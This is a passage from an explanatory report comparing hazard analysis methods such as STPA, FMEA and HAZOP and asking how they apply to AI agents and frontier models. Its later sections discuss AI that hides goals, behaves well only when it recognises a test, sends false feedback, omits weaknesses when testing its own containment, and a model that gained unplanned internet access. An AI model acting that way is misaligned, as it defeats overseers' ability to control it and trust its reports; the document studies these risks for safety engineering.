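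The experiment produced just nine group reports, three for each method, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers were not entirely neutral, since a student in their group was developing software for STPA, but they kept their hypotheses from the participants. The result is reasonable evidence that beginners given two hours will write down more requirements with STPA.

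### Two analysts and one car

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, matched the hazards from an STPA and an FMEA of the same system one by one. The system warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. Another, with long experience in industry, then did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results. Both analyses took roughly the same time, although nobody measured it precisely.

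The STPA found 22 hazards and the FMEA found 21. The researchers matched the two lists and counted 30 distinct hazards. Their table shows 11 found by both methods, 11 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. (Their text gives 9 for STPA only, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two from the FMEA.) By the table's counts, STPA alone would have missed 27% of the 30 hazards and FMEA alone 37%.

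Each method missed significant hazards that the other found. Only STPA found that the car could brake automatically when there was no need. Only FMEA found that an attacker could imitate a measuring device and that the car could fail to switch from automatic to manual braking. The failure to switch had a risk priority number of 80, the highest in the FMEA.

Leveson's theory predicts that FMEA will handle software and interactions between components poorly. The results support this only weakly. FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, and it found three of the five hazards that the researchers classed as interactions (counts derived from their percentages). STPA was clearly better at explaining causes. For example, it more often traced a hazard to a late or missing message. Neither method found any hazard due to human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

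Only one analyst used each method, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the methods rather than the analysts. A second analyst using STPA might have found some of the eight hazards the first one missed.

In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2021) cover more methods on a similar system, automatic emergency brakes. They set out to evaluate the methods with a theory of why people accept and use a technology. This may help a car maker choose a method its engineers will use, but a convenient method can still miss hazards. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail, and concludes that STPA is the better choice.

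### What STPA's developers report

Sulaman and colleagues wanted an outside comparison because earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA had come from people who created STPA or helped develop it. Leveson collected several of these earlier comparisons in a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) and reported that STPA had outperformed the older methods in every one.

| System | Older analysis | STPA |
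|---|---|---|
| US missile defence | Standard hazard analyses | Two people spent three months and found so many flaws that deployment slipped by six months |
| Japanese cargo spacecraft | A fault tree analysis required by NASA | Found everything in the fault tree analysis, plus problems with design, software and coordination between controllers |
| Procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans | An official analysis using fault trees and event trees | Found all the official causes and many more |
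| Blood gas analyser | A team spent a year on an FMEA and found 75 scenarios, but not the one that led to a recall | One person found 175 scenarios in two weeks, including nine that led to the behaviour behind the recall |
| Nuclear power plant | Fault trees, HAZOP, FMEA and others, each applied by experts in the method | Only STPA found a scenario for an accident that had really happened on that plant design |

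The nuclear comparison is the most convincing because the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, ran it with analysts who did not know about the accident. This makes it close to the invoice firm's test with planted errors. But it covered only one accident, and Leveson's short account omits how many hazards each method found and how long each analysis took.

In most of the other cases, the STPA team examined a system that someone else had already analysed. A new team will often notice something new whichever method it uses. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of a new team, another team would have had to repeat the original analysis with the old method. The STPA of the blood gas analyser also seems to have come after the recall, so the analyst may have known what had gone wrong.

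Leveson was surprised by how much less time STPA took, whereas the Stuttgart students took longest with it. Both results could be right, because the students had only just learned the method and their systems were small. An FMEA grows with the number of parts. Sulaman and colleagues cite Cody Fleming and others, who point out that STPA analysts can stop investigating a cause once they find an effective way to deal with it. STPA may therefore save more time on a large system such as a spacecraft than on a small one such as a train door.

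The eight hazards that only FMEA found in the car's braking system are evidence against Leveson's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do, at least as a description of what analysts achieve in practice. STPA might have been able to find all eight in principle, but a car maker that relied on this STPA analysis would have missed them.

### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

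If two people can use the same method and produce very different lists, a comparison with one analyst per method is hard to interpret. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with systems, therefore test the methods for *reliability* and *validity*. One test of reliability is whether the same analyst gets the same results a second time. They measure validity by how well the results match an experts' list.

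Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, tested a newer method that looks for risks across a network of tasks. They found weak to moderate reliability and validity. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

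TP is the number of credible risks the analyst found, and FN is the number the analyst missed. FP is the number of false alarms, and TN is the number of unrealistic risks the analyst rightly left out.

Suppose experts consider 100 possible risks at the invoice firm and judge 40 of them credible. One analyst lists 40 risks, of which 24 are credible. Another lists 80, of which 36 are credible.

| | Credible risks found (TP) | Credible risks missed (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Rightly left out (TN) | MCC |
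|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 24 | 16 | 16 | 44 | 0.33 |
| Second analyst | 36 | 4 | 44 | 16 | 0.20 |

The second analyst found 12 more credible risks but gets a lower score because of the false alarms. The firm might still prefer the longer list, because discussing a false alarm takes a few minutes of a meeting, while a missed risk could cost a six-figure sum. The MCC doesn't reflect this difference, so a low score doesn't always mean the hazard analysis is poor.

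Researchers have also tested the reliability and validity of STPA, Net-HARMS and a third systems method. STPA identified the most risks, but its longer list was not clearly more accurate. All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individual analysts performed poorly with Net-HARMS, but that validity rose significantly when they pooled the lists from each group. Experts who re-examined the false alarms thought some might be credible risks, so the expert list was probably incomplete.

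Sulaman and colleagues conclude from the car study that FMEA and STPA complemented each other well, since together they found more than either did alone. But pooling the work of two analysts might have done that even if both had used STPA. Anyone who recommends combining methods should compare a pair of analysts who use different methods with a pair who use the same one.

Methods for investigating past accidents have similar problems. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared AcciMap, CAST (which is based on STAMP) and a newer method called AcciNet. They found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own results. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, they call for more evidence that such methods work before people use them with confidence.

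### Does a longer list make a system safer?

A count of hazards depends heavily on how finely the analysts divide them. Carlucci and colleagues grouped about 250 loss scenarios for the coding agent into about 30, but the longer list did not make the company any safer. Counts from different methods are even harder to compare, because an FMEA lists failure modes, while an STPA can list hazards, unsafe control actions or loss scenarios.

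Severity matters as well as the number of hazards, because one hazard that could kill a pedestrian is more important than ten that would only annoy a driver. In the car study, at least, most of the hazards on both lists were serious. The researchers rated 16 of the 22 STPA hazards as catastrophic and 15 of the 21 FMEA hazards as catastrophic or critical, although the two analyses used different scales.

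Listing a hazard also protects nobody unless someone acts on it, as the Mars Polar Lander's fault tree showed. In the missile defence case, the findings led people to delay deployment and fix the system, which makes it better evidence than its lack of a control group would suggest. None of these comparisons tracked similar systems in service to see whether those analysed with one method had fewer accidents. Such a study would be very difficult because serious accidents are rare and companies that choose a newer method may differ in other ways.

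Counting hazards still has some use, because a team can't fix a hazard it hasn't noticed. The Stuttgart students identified a wider range of requirement types with STPA, which is probably a real advantage. But a fair comparison would report how many serious hazards each method missed, how much time it took, and which findings led to a design change.

### From brakes and reactors to AI

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of these methods on a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable models or a product built on one. The closest work is Carlucci and colleagues' study of the coding agent, in which a single team applied all three methods.

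Rismani and colleagues used interviews to compare people's first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre to explain FMEA and a new surgical technique to explain STPA. Participants then discussed each method for about ten minutes and imagined using it on a machine learning system they had assessed before. The interviewer alternated which method came first.

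The participants liked the structure of both methods and saw them as complementary. They thought FMEA offered no systematic way to consider how people and a model interact. STPA handled this better because it starts from the people affected and what they value. However, one ethicist warned that its diagrams would replace social relationships with inadequate proxies. Participants were unsure how either method would work for a language model or an image generator with no single intended use.

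These reactions are useful to anyone who has to persuade a company to try a method. They don't show which method would find more hazards, because nobody completed an analysis. None of the participants were experts in safety engineering, and most worked at large multinational companies.

The results from brakes and reactors may not carry over fully to AI agents. The car study's STPA began with 14 signals and commands that pass between known components, such as an order to apply the brakes, and an engineer can list these from a diagram. An AI agent with access to a web browser can take so many different actions that analysts have to group them first, and a poor grouping could hide a hazard. Analysts also have little experience with such systems to draw on. In the survey of STPA and machine learning by Qi and colleagues, one study uses ChatGPT, but only to help analyze a self-driving car.

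Some findings probably carry over to AI systems. Analysts have limited time and overlook hazards whether they are studying a brake or a chatbot, so pooling several people's lists should help with both. The size of STPA's lead is much harder to predict. It could be larger for AI agents, because so much of the danger comes from interactions between parts that work as intended, or smaller, because the control structure is harder to draw and analysts may leave out an important arrow.

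The invoice agent would be a practical system for a proper test. Researchers could build a working copy with ten planted flaws, including the shared supplier list. They could give 12 teams the same documents and two days to analyze them, with four teams using FMEA, four using HAZOP and four using STPA. They could then count how many planted flaws each team found and have independent experts judge the other hazards without knowing which method produced each list. Finally, they could combine the lists in pairs to see whether two teams using different methods find more than two teams using the same one. With three people per team, the analysis would take 72 person-days, a modest amount of work for a large AI company.

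## Do these methods hold up when the AI learns or works against its safeguards?

Flaws that researchers plant in a test don't change while the teams look for them, but an AI system can change after the analysts have finished, and it might have aims that conflict with its safeguards. Critics have also asked whether constraints could restrain an AI more capable than its overseers, and whether people agree enough about AI to list what they want to prevent.

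### Parts with aims of their own

Most hazard analysis methods were developed for parts such as valves, which behave the same whether or not an inspector is watching, and some methods still depend on this. A HAZOP team starts from what the designers intended each step to do. FRAM analysts assume that people and machines work as well as they can in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues gave HAZOP's neglect of "adversarial dynamics" as one reason for leaving the method out. None of their four FRAM patterns needs an agent that works against its monitors, so the patterns still hold, but FRAM gives analysts no way to look for deliberate interference.

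HAZOP does slightly better, because a team can use the guide word "other than" to think of a fraudster's forged letter. An agent with its own aims is harder to catch, because each step in a harmful sequence could match the designers' intention, leaving the team no deviation to record.

Estimates of how many errors get past a set of safeguards can also be too low when the errors are deliberate. In the shared supplier list example, about 41 of 2,000 payee errors got past all three checks, nearly all because of wrong entries in the list. That figure holds only if the errors are random. If whoever caused them knew about the wrong entries and exploited them, nearly all 2,000 could get past the same checks. A low rate of joint misses on random test errors therefore sets no upper limit on how many errors a deliberate opponent could get through.

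STPA holds up better because it does not rely on such rates. Leveson and Thomas define hazards regardless of their cause, so an approved payment to the wrong payee is the same hazard whether the cause is a mistake, fraud or a hostile agent. STPA's worst-case rule is of limited help here because it concerns conditions outside the system boundary, such as the wind at a nuclear plant, and the agent is inside. The more relevant rule is that a control structure "does not assume obedience". The agent may ignore the manager's commands, and its feedback may be false.

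Barrett and colleagues' prompts for loss of control include a scenario in which the AI has goals its designers did not intend and follows commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. In another, the overseers believe that testing has confirmed the AI's goals, but the AI behaved well only because it recognised the test. In a third, the AI refuses a command because obeying would breach a safety constraint. The invoice agent, for example, might be right to refuse an urgent order to pay into an unconfirmed account, so analysts can't treat every refusal as dangerous.

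### STPA-Sec: the same analysis with deliberate causes

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends STPA to deliberate harm with a method called STPA-Sec. A team of security specialists, operators and experts in the field starts with the losses it wants to prevent, then asks how the system could get into a vulnerable state, meaning one that an attacker could exploit. Security analysts often start instead with the possible attackers, ask what each wants and can do, and put barriers in their way. If they prepare for the wrong attacker, the barriers may be in the wrong place.

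The first three steps are almost the same as in ordinary STPA. In the fourth step, the team writes scenarios in which someone causes the control action on purpose, as well as the usual accidental ones.

At the invoice firm, the control action might be the clerk's approval of a payment to the wrong payee. In an accidental scenario, the agent copies the haulier's bank details into the supplier's entry. In a deliberate one, a fraudster's letter leads the agent to change the entry, or the agent changes it for some purpose of its own. The clerk has the same false belief each time, and the firm can address all of these scenarios with its existing requirement to confirm new accounts against a source the agent cannot alter. The firm doesn't have to work out which scenario it is facing, which helps with AI because it can be very hard to tell whether a model's false report was an error or a deception.

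Intent still matters when the firm chooses a safeguard. A phone call that would catch an honest mistake may miss a fraudster who expects it. STPA-Sec prompts analysts to consider deliberate causes but does little to help them work out what a particular opponent wants or can do. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* identifies another gap, in how the method handles security problems that are not safety problems, and modifies it to follow the flow of data.

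The objection therefore applies to FRAM and to any calculation that treats errors as random, but mostly not to STPA, which doesn't require well-meaning parts. Even with STPA-Sec, a company learns where a deliberate act could do harm, but not whether a capable opponent would succeed. To find that out, it needs people to play the opponent.

### Constraints on a system more capable than its overseers

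An oil and gas engineer who writes as zeshen raised a more basic doubt on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI pursue the goals people intend. Commenting on a summary of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, zeshen argued that most of the book's concepts would not apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people would probably have no part in its optimisation process and because STAMP depends on constraints: "I highly doubt an AGI can be bounded by constraints."

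The comment doesn't develop this argument, but there is a theoretical case for it. In 1956 the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can go wrong. Suppose that no single response produces the same result for two different problems. Then:

number of possible results ≥ number of problems / number of responses

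If the invoice agent can go wrong in 12 ways and the manager has 3 responses, at least 4 different results remain possible, however well the manager chooses. If only one of those results is acceptable, the manager cannot always achieve it. A more capable agent could go wrong in more ways, while the manager's options might stay the same.

However, the condition attached to the law also suggests a solution, which is to use responses that produce the same result for many different problems. If the payment software caps transfers at $50,000 a day, the cap limits the firm's daily loss whatever the agent does, and nobody has to understand the agent's reasoning to enforce it. The cap works only if the agent cannot get around it and nobody raises it without good reason. An agent that can influence the people who set the cap might get them to raise it.

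Analysts can examine much of this without knowing what happens inside the model. They can ask who may raise the limit, what information that person relies on, and who would notice if the limit stopped working. On this point zeshen partly agrees, finding STPA somewhat relevant to designing interlocks (devices that block an action until it is safe) and Leveson's advice on safety management broadly applicable.

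Barrett and colleagues support STPA with an analogy. A chief executive is a weaker intelligence than an organisation of thousands of people, yet controls it through a hierarchy, and analysts have applied STPA to such organisations. They add that AI may differ from people in speed, in how hard it pursues a goal, and in how far it can scale up deception. Another difference seems at least as important. Much of a chief executive's control comes from employees having different interests and being able to report each other, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all have the same aims and blind spots.

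They call the use of their framework for AI at or above the human level "an open question" and say that there can be no evidence for it yet. If nobody could build an effective control structure for such a system, they argue, trying to model one could show the designers that they should not build the AI. This is a good use of the method, since the designers learn something important if the analysts can't find anyone able to stop the system in time. A diagram that looks complete is less informative, because the analysts may have underestimated the AI.

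A mistake of that kind might also be impossible to correct. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, zeshen sketches a bow-tie diagram for AI and points out that if the central event is an existential catastrophe, no controls on the right would be useful, because nobody can recover from it. Safety then depends entirely on the preventive controls on the left, such as screening for dangerous capabilities and increasing a model's scale gradually.

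The same review also questions whether STAMP is relevant to machine learning while there are no large accidents to investigate. This objection is weaker, because engineers use STPA before accidents happen and investigators already had a case in the 2018 Uber crash. The doubt about far more capable AI remains, because STPA can help people find missing controls around such a system but cannot establish that the existing controls would work.

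### An analysis that goes out of date

The invoice agent may change even if its model never learns from the firm's payments. The provider can replace the model, the agent's memory grows, and someone may give it a new tool. Its surroundings can change too, for instance if many suppliers adopt a new invoice layout. A control structure may therefore be wrong within months of being drawn.

Older systems have this problem as well. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes that organisations write down the assumptions behind their safety analysis and monitor those. The approach borrows from the research organisation RAND, which developed it for US Army planning. Leveson distinguishes four kinds of action, shown here for the invented firm's assumption that the agent misreads 1 payee in 100:

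| Action | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping action | Keep the assumption true | The contract forbids the provider to replace the model without notice |
| Hedging action | Prepare for the assumption to fail | The firm holds large payments for a day, so that it can still stop them |
| Signpost | Respond to a foreseeable change in a way agreed beforehand | When the provider announces a new model, the firm reviews its STPA before switching |
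| Assumption check | Detect changes that nobody foresaw | A clerk compares a random sample of invoices with the agent's proposals every month |

The firm uses signposts to decide when to repeat an analysis. Others might be a new permission for the agent, a new type of payment or a cut in the number of clerks. Analysts don't have to start again each time if they have recorded which findings depend on which assumptions.

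Assumption checks need enough data. Suppose the agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. If the clerk samples 300 invoices a month and raises the alarm at 7 errors, the firm has only about a 39% chance of noticing the change in a given month. With 1,000 invoices and an alarm at 16 errors, the chance rises to about 84%, and about 5% of months with no change will produce a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone checks its work.

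Leveson would choose which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. Collecting more data doesn't replace this choice. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle just before *Columbia* was lost in 2003, and none of them helped predict the loss.

Monitoring is also useless if nobody acts on what it finds. At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, an audit two years before the 1984 gas release found many of the faults that later contributed to it, but the company did not make sure they were fixed. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, someone raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning.

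For AI, Carlucci and colleagues turn this into a constraint on the system itself. If a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. In STPA terms, keeping the analysis current becomes something the company has to control, with someone responsible for it.

This is a good answer to gradual changes and to sudden ones that people can anticipate, such as a new model. It is less convincing for an ability that nobody has thought of, because people can't monitor an assumption they don't know they are making. Leveson derives the list of assumptions largely from STPA, so anything the original analysis missed is likely to go unmonitored.

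### Losses that people disagree about

Almost everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether losing control of an AI system is a loss in itself. Barrett and colleagues describe one view that it is, because it harms people psychologically whatever happens next. The more common view is that losing control is a hazard that may lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues classify it as a loss.

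Suppose the invoice agent pays every supplier correctly for a year, but nobody at the firm could have stopped it. If loss of control counts as a loss in itself, the firm has already suffered one, whereas if it counts as a hazard, the firm was only at risk of a loss and was lucky to avoid it. Both views lead to the requirement that someone must be able to stop the agent, because STPA analysts try to prevent hazards as well as losses. The distinction matters more when the firm sets priorities, because a manager who sees only a possible loss of money may accept a risk that someone who counts loss of control as a loss would refuse.

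Disagreements about safety constraints can be harder to deal with. Barrett and colleagues point out that governments differ over how much risk is acceptable, and that AI companies may not be able to agree on common standards. They also mention Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A simple example shows the difficulty. Three managers at the invoice firm rank three ways to treat a supplier's new bank account:

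| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Phone the supplier | Wait a week | Pay at once and insure |
| Legal manager | Wait a week | Pay at once and insure | Phone the supplier |
| Purchasing manager | Pay at once and insure | Phone the supplier | Wait a week |

Two of the three prefer phoning to waiting, two prefer waiting to paying at once, and two prefer paying at once to phoning. Whichever option the firm picks, a majority would rather have a different one.

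STPA avoids part of this problem because its list of losses doesn't have to be a single ranking. Analysts can list what each group with a stake in the system regards as unacceptable, even if other groups disagree. Conventional engineering needs this too. For example, one hazard in Leveson and Thomas's handbook is a drone failing to complete a surveillance mission, which the people under surveillance might welcome.

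The analysts can also record who objected to an entry, why, and who made the final decision. Carlucci and colleagues say that these methods are meant to make such judgements auditable, not to eliminate them. For example, if the firm decides to hold all payments to new foreign accounts, a supplier could see from the record that someone had considered the delay and accepted it.

The wording of a loss can still leave out what matters most to the people affected. Kroll and colleagues ask whether the language of safety engineering might narrow the "rich, thick view" of social and ethical harm that activists and researchers want. The firm might write "payment delayed by two days" when the supplier mainly objects to being treated as a suspected fraudster because of where it banks. The analysts could add that as a separate loss, but they would probably have to ask the supplier to find out about it.

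Naming the stakeholders shows where they disagree, which is enough for a team to look for hazards on everyone's list. When preventing one group's loss causes another's, someone with authority still has to decide what to do. The organisation that pays for the analysis usually also chooses whom to consult.

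## Do AI developers and regulators use these methods, and what would that cost?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities the companies test for and the safeguards they will add if a model develops them. In September 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* reviewed how these companies and Meta identify hazards. Their frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a structured method such as STPA or HAZOP. A company may use such a method without publishing it. Google's reliability engineers, for example, were already using STPA, although Google DeepMind's framework did not describe it.

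Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and on tendencies, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. Companies give less systematic attention to where a model will run and what it can access. For example, a test of hacking skill produces the same score whether the model will run in a sandbox or with an administrator's password.

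Tests before deployment can also miss problems that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This response is sensible, but it relies on a failure happening first, while the harm is still small.

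### The pause that OpenAI reported in November 2026

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. The document also covers OpenAI's new safety cases and its reviews of a model before staff may use it and again before release.

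An STPA team would treat the model's isolation as something that people and software have to maintain. It would ask:

- Who could open a connection between a research model and the internet, and whose job was it to check that none was open?
- What did the people in charge believe about the model's isolation, and how did they know?
- How long did the model have access before anyone noticed, and how much longer before someone with the authority to stop it found out?
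- Who decided that training could resume, and on what evidence?

Training without a live connection is a strong remedy because, like a cap on the invoice firm's daily payments, it limits the harm whatever the model tries to do. The continual testing is harder to rely on if the models that test the containment are also the ones it has to hold, because a model with aims of its own could leave a weakness out of its report. An analyst would want to know who else tests the containment, and whether those people or programs rely on anything the models produce.

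A hazard analysis could also improve the safety cases, because their writers can only address hazards they know about. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests checking that the safety case deals with each loss scenario from an STPA. It also argues that high assurance is impossible without a systematic method. That may be true, but a systematic method is not enough, since the STPA of the car's emergency brakes missed 8 of the 30 known hazards.

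### What the rules leave to the developer

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and how they incorporate national and international standards. The framework must also cover how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

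The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for other large-scale risks and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. As Ziosi and colleagues note, the EU's list of possible sources of risk goes beyond capabilities. It includes a model's tendencies, its *affordances* (what its access and tools allow it to do) and its context.

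Both sets of rules leave the choice of method to the developer, who could produce these scenarios with an STPA or a short brainstorming session. The US rule for chemical plants lists HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees as acceptable methods, but people who check an AI developer's framework have no comparable list.

Technical standards could eventually provide one. OpenAI lists ISO 42001, an AI management standard, among those that inform its approach to the Californian and European rules. However, Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk standards mainly cover narrow systems, which do one kind of task. More general standards describe HAZOP and FMEA, but engineers developed those methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour.

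Ziosi and colleagues list two open problems in identifying where risks come from. The first is how to account systematically for affordances, deployment and the way people use a model. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree on what to do but organisations don't do it well. The second is how to find risks that arise from complex interactions or that nobody has thought of. They class this as a mismatch with established risk management, so better use of existing techniques may not solve it. STPA could help with both problems, although the evidence on interactions is still limited.

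Past incidents are only a partial guide because the public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports and may over-represent events that attracted attention. Developers also often judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own last model or a competitor's. If every release added 10% to the risk, eight releases would more than double it, though no single increase would look large.

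### What happened when Google tried STPA

In an early pilot of STPA at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months to analyse the reliability of a service. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* quotes a 2021 account by Tim Falzone and John Thomas, who judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but causes are easier to recognise after an incident, and Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

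Falzone and Treynor Sloss write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that Google wanted a new approach because error budgets, which its engineers had long used, don't suit every kind of failure. An error budget is an agreed allowance for downtime, and Kroll and colleagues recommend it as a model. Such an allowance makes sense for a slow web page but not for a privacy breach or lost data, which Google wants to prevent altogether.

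They describe a significant outage in 2021 that began with a program for saving computing resources. The program checked how much each service was using and reduced the service's quota if the quota was too high. It received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, so it calculated a quota too small for the service to run on. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused the outage.

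The invoice firm's clerk has a similar problem, because the decision follows reasonably from information that is wrong. Google's engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to where its figures came from. The article uses STPA to explain the outage but does not show that anyone had found this scenario beforehand. It also reports that later analyses of other systems each took weeks of engineering time and found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage.

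The example that took the least work comes from Google Maps. In the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a design for adding road closures to the map. The software would compare each new file of current closures with the previous one and add any closure that appeared only in the new file. If the request to add a closure failed, the software would never retry it, because the closure would be in both files at the next comparison. Google Maps could then send drivers down a street closed for a parade.

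*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes an analysis in which five engineers spent about 27 hours in total and found seven design flaws, three of them in the first 90-minute session. The 27 hours included fixing the flaws, which was quick because nobody had built the system yet and the engineers only had to rewrite the design document. Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaws later would have taken months.

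They describe the case as one where "no component failed". That is only partly right, because in Klein's account the problem starts with a failed request. Analysts could have found the flaw with an FMEA by asking what happens if that request fails. Nobody tried this, so the case is good evidence for analysing a design early but weak evidence for choosing STPA over an older method.

The engineers had examined only about 20% of the control structure. Google rarely completes an STPA, usually because the first fifth of the analysis reveals so much to fix. Its engineers also rank findings partly by the cost of fixing them, which Snover says departs from MIT's stricter approach. This approach is reasonable for most commercial software, but it would be poorly suited to hazards that are too serious to discover later, which may be in the unexamined 80%.

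### Training people takes longer than training sessions

Klein and colleagues say that Google first used STPA in 2020 and that it has since spread to other products. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the company has "adopted" STAMP, while a Google overview page uses the more cautious word "exploring".

Teaching people to use it has been the slow part. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that training began in 2021 with a class of 40. Engineers found the rocket and spacecraft disasters used as examples interesting but could not see how they applied to software, so the trainers switched to examples from Google. In one early course, seven participants each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice.

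A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half the people who registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google has since tried short tutorials and recorded lessons with homework, so that engineers start analysing their own system as they learn. Buying a training course would probably not be enough to get an AI company's teams to do the same.

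### A rough budget for an AI company

The US Air Force took only about one to two weeks to apply STPA before a flight test of AI-flown aircraft, according to Young and Thomas's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026). Practice may reduce the work further. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), which applies the method to a training programme in generative AI, proposes templates and shortcuts to make later analyses easier.

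If "part-time" in Google's pilot meant half-time, the pilot took five person-months. Suppose an AI company also spent five person-months on its first analysis, then one more updating it for each of six model releases. The total would be 11 person-months in the first year, or about one full-time job. Each update should take less work than the first analysis because the team can reuse the control structure and look for the control actions that a change affects.

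This estimate leaves out the time of the people the analysts must question and the cost of acting on the findings. For high-consequence projects, Young and Thomas also recommend certified practitioners, a written plan and a formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer. Both helped develop STPA methods, so they have an interest in this advice, but Google's difficulties suggest that expert help is worth paying for.

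An analysis still seems cheap compared with an interruption like the one OpenAI reported. Nobody can say whether an STPA would have prevented that interruption, but the company would need to prevent only a few like it to recover the cost of one analyst.

### Can a language model do part of the work?

Language models can already write fault trees, FMEA tables and HAZOP reports. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects the results of several tests. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses about hazards. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA. S. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP and found that only 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

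These studies date from 2023 to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the error rates are probably out of date. The studies measure the quality of what a model wrote, but a team that relies on a model's list also needs to know what it leaves out.

Siddique is mainly concerned about engineers starting from a machine-generated draft. The draft suggests which kinds of hazard to consider, and checking it takes time the engineer could have spent looking for others. For example, a polished list of mechanical faults in a care robot could distract the engineer from how a person with dementia might respond to the robot's warnings. If the engineer does think of a new hazard, it may seem less credible because the model didn't list it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

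Siddique turns this into a formula. Let A be the share of hazards the AI finds, H the share an engineer would find alone, and s the share of the engineer's ability that survives all four effects:

share found = A + (1 − A) × s × H

In Siddique's example, the AI finds 65% and the engineer alone would find 85%. After seeing the draft, the engineer considers 80% of the possibilities, has 30% of the effort left for independent search, keeps 70% of the findings the AI did not share, and has 60% of the original time. Multiplying these four percentages gives an s of about 0.10, so the two together find 68%, well below the engineer's 85% alone.

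These values are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The formula assumes, for instance, that an engineer with 30% of the effort finds 30% as much, but people tend to find the easiest hazards first. Some evidence for the general worry comes from another field. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

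Siddique compares this arrangement with three others. If the AI only handles formatting and cross-references, the share found is 84%. If people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, the share is 88%, but that figure assumes three engineers instead of one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%, which is less than the engineer finds alone. This result cannot be right, because adding a second list does not remove anything from the first.

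The remaining arrangement is more useful. The engineer writes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing. This raises the share found to 90% with only one engineer, and it costs little because the engineer uses the same tool later in the process.

Whether the engineers or the AI list hazards first may matter less as models improve. By Siddique's formula, starting from the AI's draft does no harm once the AI alone finds about 84% of the hazards. The text gives 74%, but that does not follow from the formula. If the AI found 90%, the two orders would yield 91% and 92% of the hazards. Nobody yet knows what share current models find in a real hazard analysis, so it seems wise for engineers to write their own list first.

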